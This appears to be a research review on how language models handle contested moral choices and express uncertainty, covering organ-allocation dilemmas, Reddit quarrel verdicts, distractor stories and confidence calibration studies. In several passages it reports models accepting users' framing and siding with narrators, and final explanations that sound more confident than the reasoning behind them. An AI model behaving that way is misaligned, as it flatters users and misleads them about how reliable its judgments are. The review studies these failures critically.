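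In a third set of choices, some included a patient who was better on every attribute. More than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. Other choices came from a study designed to find trade-offs that divide people. In several of these, most models consistently preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to the time a patient had already waited.

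### A coin toss or more information

A forced choice can't record hesitation, so Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 choices with a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it fairly evenly across the choices, while most models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than any other model, but much less than people did.

The researchers then replaced the coin with options saying that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that more information is needed. The models rarely chose any of these, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A later section covers how answer labels affect results in general.

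Choosing the coin can be a firm decision that a lottery is the fairest way to treat two people with equally strong claims, whereas asking for more information implies that some further fact could settle the matter, such as how long each patient would live with the transplant. A model could reasonably request that fact but never choose the coin, so the near absence of both answers is stronger evidence of decisiveness than the near absence of either one alone.

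Models may not be equally decisive about every kind of moral dilemma. When they could pass a dilemma about a self-driving car to a person, they did so most of the time, as described earlier. Those experiments used different models and prompts from the coin-toss experiments and offered a different way to avoid choosing, so models that are reluctant to toss a coin may still be willing to hand over the decision.

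### Teaching models to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on the choices of 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models trained on 30 choices from each person and then predicted the other 10.

Before training, none of the four models chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, and their accuracy at predicting which of the three answers a person gave rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. But in more than 60% of the cases where the models chose the coin, the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed the coin. The researchers conclude that training made the models hesitate more without teaching them when to hesitate.

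This may be too harsh, because the models had to predict individual answers without knowing who was answering. Suppose people toss the coin 30% of the time for a certain kind of pair, and nothing in the prompt indicates which people will. A model that learned this rate and tossed the coin at random 30% of the time would seem to fail badly, because people would have chosen a patient in 70% of the cases where it tossed the coin, and it would miss 70% of their coin tosses.

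Results from two simpler programs support this reading. A decision tree and a small neural network, fitted only to these data, reached 64.4% and 66.6% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for Qwen3 14B, the best of the trained language models. It may not be possible to predict answers much more accurately without knowing who is answering. A fairer test of hesitation would group similar pairs of patients and check whether models toss the coin more often in the groups where people do.

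### Can one model be compared with many people?

The 17.3% figure for people comes from many individuals, while each model's figure comes from repeated answers by one system. Critics say such a comparison is unfair. If 83 people always choose one patient and 17 always choose the other, the group is divided even though no individual ever changes their answer. A model that gives the same answer 60 times may be no more rigid than any of these people.

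Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating a model as a population. Many users may consult the same model, so its answers replace judgments that many people would otherwise have made. If those answers are nearly always identical, users won't see that others disagree. Even when the researchers showed models some of an individual's choices, the models couldn't reproduce that person's preferences.

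The reply justifies measuring the difference, but it doesn't show that a model should copy the human spread. If 17% of people favour Patient B, that is a poor reason to give B the kidney 17% of the time, because patients in the same position would then be treated differently by chance. A model could instead always recommend the same patient and add that about one person in six would choose the other. Much of this objection doesn't apply to the coin-toss experiment, where individual people declined to choose and individual model responses mostly didn't.

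*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models can describe how people disagree on moral questions. The researchers had 727 Americans rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). They then compared several ways of getting GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 32B to reproduce the distribution of those ratings. The usual method is to ask a model for its own rating many times, in this case 500. The alternatives are to ask once for an estimate of how people would answer, either as the share who would choose each rating or as an average and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread).

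One way to measure the distance between people's answers and a model's is to add up the absolute differences in the share for each option and halve the total. If 83% of people choose one option and 17% the other, and a model's repeated answers split 99 to 1, the distance is (0.16 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.16. If the model instead estimates that people would split 75 to 25, the distance is 0.08.

Asking a model for the distribution of people's ratings generally worked better than sampling its own answer repeatedly, though the best wording depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it estimated the share for each rating. GPT-3.5 did poorly at that but better when it estimated an average and a standard deviation. Qwen3 32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The researchers found the same advantage when they gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B survey questions about family life from 32 countries.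 A model that gives nearly identical answers each time may therefore still provide useful information about how much people disagree.

GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the real values, so they accounted for only about 28% of the variation between scenarios. Individuals were even harder to predict. When Llama received a survey participant's age, sex, religion and other details, its answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with that person's.

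GPT-5 was also less confident in its ratings when people disagreed more (correlation −0.44). But its confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini's errors were somewhat larger when it was more confident. Low confidence from these models may therefore be a useful sign that a question divides people, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer is close to the human average.

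People's ratings of a moral question may vary widely because the question is confusing rather than morally difficult. Dillion and colleagues also tested scenarios from an earlier study, including one in which somebody "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". Participants found that study's reworded scenarios more confusing than the others, and their ratings varied more. Anyone who uses human disagreement as the standard for a model's hesitation should first check that people understood the question.

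### Random noise in Moral Machine dilemmas

If models are too decisive, making their answers less predictable might help. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dropouts in Confidence* with 32 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families. The models chose "Case 1" or "Case 2" in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars.

The researchers added noise to the model's attention, which determines how much each word in a text influences how the others are processed. They randomly set 5% or 10% of the attention weights to zero while the model processed a dilemma. This technique, called dropout, is normally used only during training.

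They estimated nine preferences for each model from 10,000 dilemmas, such as how much more likely it was to spare someone young than someone old. They then measured the distance from the preferences of the people who took the original survey:

d = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + … + (h₉ − m₉)²],

where h stands for the human preferences and m for the model's. A smaller distance means that the model's choices were more like people's. With 10% dropout, 24 models moved closer to people, seven moved away and one stayed the same. Some examples:

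| Model | Distance without noise | Distance with 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.81 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.17 | 1.29 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing a model's overconfidence can bring its choices closer to human intuitions. Their measurements make this explanation doubtful, because the models' average entropy on individual dilemmas barely changed, while the entropy of the average answer over all the dilemmas rose.

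For example, suppose a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in each of two dilemmas. The average is also 0.9, so the entropy is 0.47 bits both for the average and for each dilemma. With noise, the model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in one dilemma and 0.1 in the other. The average is now 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy in each dilemma is still 0.47 bits. The model has lost its overall tendency to say "Case 1" but is as decided as before about each dilemma.

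That could be an improvement if the noise weakened a habit of favouring one answer and let the details of the dilemma matter more. But if each dilemma ran with its own random noise, the noise itself would make the answers vary between dilemmas and raise the same measure. The researchers could separate the two effects by running each dilemma many times with different noise and checking whether the new answers stayed the same.

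Noise can also reduce the distance by weakening strong preferences. Suppose people favour the young by 0.5 and a model favours them by 0.9. If noise weakens the model's preference by a fifth, to 0.72, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.22. The same noise would move a model that already matched people at 0.5 away from them, to 0.4. Weaker preferences can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 8B tended to save the smaller group without noise and the larger group with it. A comparison with a model that chooses at random in every dilemma would show how much of the improvement could come from weaker preferences alone.

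Even if noise did lower a model's confidence in its answer to each dilemma, this would not show that the model had detected a moral conflict. The figures below are invented, and give the probability that each of three models assigns to its preferred option.

| | Clear choice | Contested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive model | 98% | 98% |
| Same model with noise | 80% | 80% |
| Model that recognises the conflict | 98% | 55% |

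A model that detects a moral conflict should be less confident only where good reasons point both ways, whereas a noisy model is less confident about everything, including whether to save five people or one when nothing else differs. The original Moral Machine data allow a rough comparison between clear and divisive cases. People strongly preferred to save more lives, but were divided on whether a self-driving car should swerve or stay on course when that was the only difference. Most of the 32 models were about equally confident on both questions.

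### Recognising that a choice is contested

Researchers can also ask models directly whether a decision is finely balanced. *CLASH* (2025) contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas, each of which describes a person's values and asks how that person would judge an action. The right answer is sometimes "ambivalent". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, among the strongest models in the original test, identified fewer than half of the ambivalent cases but did much better when the person's values clearly supported or opposed the action. Since the model only has to apply the values it is given, a firm moral view of its own would not justify missing the ambivalent cases.

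A test also needs clear choices to rule out general caution, and an experiment with MoralChoice in October 2026 included both clear choices and dilemmas on which people hesitate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested four versions of Gemma 4 4B, a small open model: unchanged, after the training described below, and with each of two sets of four worked examples in the prompt. They chose one set to encourage consistent answers and the other at random.

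| Version | Contested scenarios recognised as contested | Clear scenarios called irresolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| After training | 19.1% | 0.5% |
| With chosen examples | 22.1% | 5.5% |
| With random examples | 30.3% | 17.5% |

Random examples led the model to call contested scenarios irresolvable at the highest rate, nearly twice that of the unchanged model. But they also led it to call 103 of the 587 clear scenarios irresolvable, up from five. The gap between the rates for contested and clear scenarios fell from about 15 points to 13, so most of the apparent gain was general caution. Training widened the gap to nearly 19 points, although the trained model still missed four out of five contested scenarios.

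### A model trained to argue well

The training was supposed to improve the model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of its answers in both orders to judge which was better argued. If its verdict depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a deduction for length.

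After two rounds of training, the model's answers contained more words like "must" and "should" and fewer like "because" and "although". The researchers then tested it on MoralChoice, on posts by people seeking advice about everyday conflicts, and on fables with a choice of five morals.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of options, contested scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
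| Verdict changed with the order of options, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more direct and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgment didn't improve on any other measure. In many disputes, it still sided with whoever was telling the story, and it accepted users' assumptions slightly more often.

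The framing figures are rough because the model graded its own replies. When a larger Gemma model graded the same replies, the rate of accepting the framing was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The two graders' rates differ enormously, but both rose after training. The results for order, siding with the narrator and fables didn't depend on either grader.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will take its premises from the easiest source, usually the user's message. They haven't tested this directly, but the worked examples had a similar effect. With the chosen examples, the untrained model's verdicts changed with the order in only 2.1% of contested scenarios, and it sided with the narrator less often (26.8%). Yet by its own grading, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies.

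A stable verdict is therefore weak evidence of careful judgment. A model that always gives the kidney to the younger patient will never change its answer when the patients swap places, however strong the case for the older one. Training also improved stability on only some tasks. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. The experiment covers one small model, and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. But two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's written reasoning, made its verdicts about as stable and left it siding with the narrator more often.

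## Everyday moral disputes told with facts left out

People who ask a model to judge a quarrel usually give only their own side. Suppose a user writes: "I lent my brother my car for the afternoon. He brought it back four hours late, so I missed a friend's birthday dinner, and I told him he could never borrow it again. Was I wrong?" Most people would probably side with the user. The verdict reverses if the user adds, "He was late because he had to drive our father to hospital, and he phoned to tell me." An irrelevant detail, such as "The car is a blue hatchback," shouldn't change it.

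The original message is missing information, like a mathematics problem with a number removed, because two ways of completing the story lead to different answers. But the gap is harder to notice because the story seems complete without the hospital, which the user may have left out because it weakens their case.

An undisclosed fact could also reverse almost any verdict, so a model that asked for more information whenever such a fact might exist would almost never reach one. It has to estimate how likely it is that such a fact was left out. Here it could give a conditional answer, such as "You weren't wrong if he was just careless. Did he say why he was late?"

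### Questions whose answers would change the verdict

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to generate clarifying questions automatically. It started from Delphi, a model that rates a short description of an action as good, okay or bad. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but not if they are a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is usually a more useful question than "When did you offer it?"

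During training, one model writes a question and a second imagines two answers, one that supports the initial judgment and one that undermines it. The system merges each answer with the original description, and Delphi rates both versions. The reward is based on how far apart Delphi's two sets of probabilities, P and Q, are:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2,

where H is the entropy. To simplify, suppose there are only two ratings, and Delphi gives "good" a probability of 0.9 if the coffee is for a colleague and 0.1 if it is for a toddler. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. P and Q each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the question scores 0.53. If "in the morning" and "in the afternoon" both leave the probability at 0.9, asking about the time scores 0.

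Human raters found the resulting questions more relevant and informative than those of several comparison systems, and more likely to have answers that would strengthen or reverse a judgment. But the reward does not account for how likely each imagined answer is. "Was there anything in the coffee?" could score well because one possible answer is poison, although hardly anyone would give that answer. The system also asks a question every time, so it doesn't learn when a question is unnecessary.

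Such questions are hard to grade because people rarely ask the same one. Pyatkin and colleagues had five people write a question about each of 6,425 situations. Two or more of them asked exactly the same thing in only 10% of the situations. About tipping, for example, one person asked whether the service was good and another asked whether the user could afford it. Both questions are sensible, so a grader can't mark a question wrong just because it differs from an expected one.

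### Nearly 3,000 quarrels from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reported a much larger test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge it. The strangers can blame the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, or say there is not enough information. This last verdict means that a further fact could decide the matter, whereas blaming nobody is a judgment on the known facts.

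The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three had surface changes: a background sentence removed, a trivial detail changed, or an irrelevant sentence added. Two changed the viewpoint, either by removing the forum's vocabulary or by retelling the story about "the main person". The other six contained a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

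The researchers also varied how they asked for a verdict. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Other versions reversed that order, moved the instructions to the system prompt, or gave the post with no instructions. When there were no instructions, a model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
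|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
| No change, three runs disagree | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

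The last row shows how often a model gave more than one verdict when it received the same prompt three times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface changes had largely the same effect as this random variation. Their comparison understates the effect of the surface changes, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one altered version has to differ from the usual verdict. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from their majority only about 12% of the time. The surface changes therefore probably did alter some verdicts, especially those of GPT-4.1. A few of those changes in verdict may have been reasonable. In a dispute about body image, for instance, the sentence that Gemini removed as "non-essential" gave the narrator's height, age and weight.

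The effect of viewpoint is also hard to isolate. When the researchers changed the viewpoint, they also dropped the forum's name from the instructions and used different labels for the verdicts. Other changes to the instructions altered more than a fifth of verdicts by themselves, so the missing name and new labels could account for much of the 24.3%.

The figures for the different ways of asking come from 100 unaltered posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1 had given each of the four substantive verdicts equally often. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The smaller set had a larger share of the less stable verdicts, which blamed both parties or neither. As a result, the way of asking appears to matter more relative to the wording of the story than it would on ordinary posts.

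The version without instructions is the closest to how people normally consult a model. In that version, the narrator was judged at fault in 9.2% of verdicts, compared with 38.2% in the standard format. People who ask for advice after giving a one-sided account may therefore seldom hear that they were in the wrong.

### "Not enough information" as a verdict

Models hardly ever chose this verdict when they had to pick a label. They chose it for 0.2% of the unaltered posts when the explanation came first, and for 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt.

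Without instructions the rate was 21.0%, but this doesn't mean that models noticed missing facts. For posts in the forum's own style, a reply counted toward this rate if it gave advice without blaming or clearing anyone. The model that sorted the replies also overused this category, assigning 40% of a validation sample to it, while human annotators assigned 15–19%.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that models gave to each verdict on 250 posts from the same forum. The average probability of "not enough information" was 0.0% for GPT-4.1, 0.4% for Qwen3 4B, 5.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 6.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The higher figures don't necessarily reflect better judgment, since Llama also gave almost equal probabilities to blaming the narrator and blaming the other party, and may just have been less decisive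 about everything.

A low rate isn't necessarily a mistake either, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded posts of fewer than 1,000 characters, and many of the remaining posts may contain everything needed to judge them. The experiment removed only unimportant sentences, so it can't show whether models detect that a decisive fact is missing.

Some scoring rules would also give a model no credit for asking for missing facts. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses similar disputes, and its instructions for judging verdicts put replies that only request information in the same category as refusals.

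### Hedges that disappear from the explanation

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted hedging words, such as "seems", "might" and "perhaps", in the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. QwQ hedged the most, with 3.9 such words per 100. Claude hedged only 3% less in its final explanations than in its reasoning, but QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 hedged about a third less. Users of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 would therefore see a more confident account than the reasoning behind it.

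A model can legitimately drop a hedge after resolving the doubt behind it, but that doesn't seem to have happened often. Another model rated the reasoning and found a serious attempt to test or reconsider the verdict in 50% of Claude's cases, 21.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 14% of QwQ's. In 58% of all cases, the model had taken a side within the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both parties. A model that decides this early is presumably less likely to consider what the other party would say.

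Reasoning didn't make the verdicts much more stable either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 69.2% of the posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. The figures were 61.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 58.6% for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

### Naming the missing facts on request

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) separately scored how well models identify what else they would need to find out, because verdicts alone can't show this. Given short cases, six models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action, and said what other information might matter. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers on each of these points.

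The first 12 cases came from published research. In one, a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two patients. For a second experiment with new participants, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases that avoided morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In one of these, which never uses the word "neglect", Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue. It is a warm day after rain, and he hears a train. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He rejects the home and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to mention it to anyone else.

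Kilov and colleagues gave each group of answers a strength β, which they estimated from the comparisons. The probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is

1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

Lay people's answers have a strength of 0, so a model with a strength of 0.22 would win about 55% of its comparisons with them.

DeepSeek V3 (0.22), Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) did better than the lay people on missing information in the published cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 were not clearly different from the lay people. Only Gemini did better than the lay people in the new cases. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than lay people on any of the five points.

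The models had more trouble picking out the relevant features. Four of the six did better than lay people in the published cases, but none did in the new cases, where three did worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14). A strength of −0.35 means winning about 41% of comparisons. Gemini was worse than lay people at recognising which of the given facts mattered but better at naming missing facts, which suggests that the two abilities are partly separate.

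The irrelevant details are a plausible reason for the decline, but the new cases differed in other ways. The published cases might have been in the models' training data, and different people answered and judged the new ones. Testing the same cases with and without the irrelevant details would isolate their effect. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers selected the best one for each case.

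The experiment also made gaps easier to notice than in ordinary use. Everyone had to answer a direct question about what other information might be relevant, and had to make a recommendation regardless of the answer. A model could therefore score well on identifying missing information even if it would never have mentioned it unprompted, just as models found far more faulty premises in mathematics problems when told to look for them.

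### Irrelevant stories before a moral choice

Shaw and colleagues tested irrelevant material more directly by placing an unrelated story before a moral scenario. An unpleasant story describes a foul-smelling drunk at a railway station, and a neutral one describes untangling one's hair after a party. The scenarios came from MoralChoice, the survey with clear and contested choices. The first three columns of figures show the average probability of the right action in clear scenarios. The last column shows how much an unpleasant story changed the model's probabilities in contested scenarios, in either direction.

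| Model | Clear, no story | Clear, neutral story | Clear, unpleasant story | Contested, average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 16.4 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 11.4 points |

Llama's results changed the most in clear scenarios, mostly because there was a story of any kind before the question. A neutral story lowered the probability of the right action by 21 points, and making the story unpleasant lowered it by another 9. GPT-4.1's probabilities were steady when the choice was clear, but for contested choices they moved by 10 to 11 points on average after every kind of story.

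Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help. The models may have misunderstood the task, because the stories describe what happens to "you" and the question asks what "you" would do. In one case, Qwen3 4B wrote that the user might be in a bad mood after the earlier experience. It was apparently predicting how an irritated person would behave instead of choosing the right action.

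### Which changes of verdict are justified

A model should change its verdict when a new fact bears on the dispute and keep it otherwise. A high rate of changed verdicts can therefore be good or bad, depending on what the researchers altered. In the quarrel about the borrowed car, the user might add any of the following.

| Addition | Effect the addition should have |
|---|---|
| "He was late because he drove our father to hospital." | Reverses the verdict |
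| "He has brought it back late three times before." | Strengthens the case against him |
| "Everyone I've told says I was right." | Little, if they heard only this account |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong." | None |
| "The car is a blue hatchback." | None |

The persuasive remarks in the Reddit experiment were a mixture of these kinds. "They've done this kind of thing before" is evidence about the other party, so at least some of the verdict changes it caused were probably reasonable. When the narrator said that other people disapproved, verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. That increase could be reasonable if those people knew both sides.

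By contrast, the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" contains no new fact about the quarrel, but it increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When this sentence replaced his closing question, three blamed him. Sycophancy would have made the models more likely to side with him, so they may have treated his self-defence as a sign of guilt.

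*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke et al., June 2026) separated relevant facts, irrelevant remarks and opinions more cleanly. It reported 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated each recommendation from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

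Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no effect on the recommendations. A relevant new fact moved them by up to 0.66 points on average in everyday dilemmas. For example, after a model advised a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, the guest might reply that they had no internet access and were leaving in two hours.

The user's opinion mattered much less. When the user said "I think I should" or "I think I should not", the GPT and Gemini models moved towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, though by as much as 1.5 in individual cases. Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. On a factual question, a confident user may know something the model doesn't, but a moral opinion without an argument usually gives it no new reason to change its answer. But when the choice is the user's own, "I think I should" can reveal how much they care about one of the outcomes.

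Facts had much more influence than opinions, which is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because small talk about the weather is easier to dismiss than an irrelevant detail of the dispute itself. The researchers also had a model write every new fact to oppose the advice already given, so some of the change in advice may have been a response to disagreement. Adding a weak objection of the same length for comparison would show how much of the change came from disagreement alone.

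A model may also stick to its answer against the user's opinion because it tends not to change its answers for any reason, as seemed to be the case for Opus 5 on factual questions. In dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, Opus 4.6's answers moved by only 0.15 points on average when the new fact favoured acting, but they moved more when the fact weighed against acting.

All four models also tended to favour whichever argument came last when the user gave the arguments for and against an action in separate messages. Reversing the order switched the recommendation between doing and not doing the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so some of these switches may be random, but chance wouldn't consistently favour the later argument. A user who mentions the drive to the hospital at the end of a conversation could therefore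 get a different verdict from one who gives the same facts but mentions the drive at the start.

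## Whether the doubt in an answer matches the model's own uncertainty

When a model writes "it's probably Lyon", a user might conclude that such answers are usually right, that the model could answer differently if asked again, or that it would look the answer up if it could. Researchers test these three conclusions separately by comparing stated confidence with accuracy, hedging words with how much the model's answers vary over repeated runs, and stated confidence with what the model does next.

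A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and says it is 80% sure of each answer.

| | 60 familiar questions | 40 obscure questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Runs that repeat the same answer | 100% | 50% | 80% |

This model is perfectly calibrated, but it sounds too doubtful about answers it gives in every run and too sure of answers it gives only half the time. A model can also express its own consistency accurately and still be wrong, as when it names Sydney as Australia's capital in every run without a hedge.

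*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term "faithful uncertainty" for a match between the doubt a model expresses and how much its answers vary. It reports that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scale gives every level of consistency equal weight, so a model that never hedged would score about 0.5.

### Confidence and accuracy since 2023

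Early chat models rarely expressed doubt unless users asked for it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models between June and November 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, 65% did, and six of the nine models expressed certainty significantly more often than they hedged. Answers that expressed certainty were wrong less often than hedged answers (47% compared with 68%), but still too often to justify that certainty.

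Leaving out a hedge matters because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. In the same study, 25 people saw the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after a claim of certainty, and almost as often after a plain "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The researchers traced part of the models' overconfidence to training on human ratings, because raters tended to mark down text that expressed uncertainty.

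Some newer models give much more useful probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. These were split equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, questions asking for a particular word in a well-known text, and questions about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right. The last column of the table shows the Brier score that each model would have received by stating its own average accuracy for every question.

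| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

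ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the scores with 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and always saying 25%. Five models did worse than that. This is a strange standard, because a random guesser is easy to predict. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the 0.1875 mark, but it beat the 0.220 it would have received for constant confidence, so its numbers did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. The calculated column also distinguishes the two leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score owes more to its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6's owes more to knowing which answers were doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better by saying 55% every time.

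The prompt explained that 25 means a random guess, which made it easier to score well on the unknowable questions. The better models often answered 25, although they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. The human result is also hard to interpret, because it comes from one person who had internet access and a minute per question.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several frontier models became more overconfident about their chances of success as they worked through a long task.

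### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

A model that writes "perhaps" when it is nearly sure would mislead readers at first, but they could learn to interpret the word if the model always used it the same way. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this weaker kind of consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They used 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions on different subjects.

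The researchers told the models to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model check how many contradicted it. If 2 out of 10 did, the sentence had a consistency of 0.8. They then averaged the consistencies of all the sentences that contained a given phrase. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the phrase had a value of 0.7 for that model on that set. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

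The table shows the average gap between a sentence's consistency and its phrase's value, first on new questions from the same set and then on other sets. The last two columns show how similarly a model ranked its phrases on different sets, where 1 means the same order.

| Model | Gap, same set | Gap, other sets | Ranking agreement | Agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
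| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Some gap is unavoidable, because even a careful speaker uses "probably" for a range of probabilities. The larger gap on other sets is a bigger problem. Phrases tended to correspond to higher probabilities on sets where the model was more accurate, so a reader would need to know how hard the task was in order to interpret "probably" correctly.

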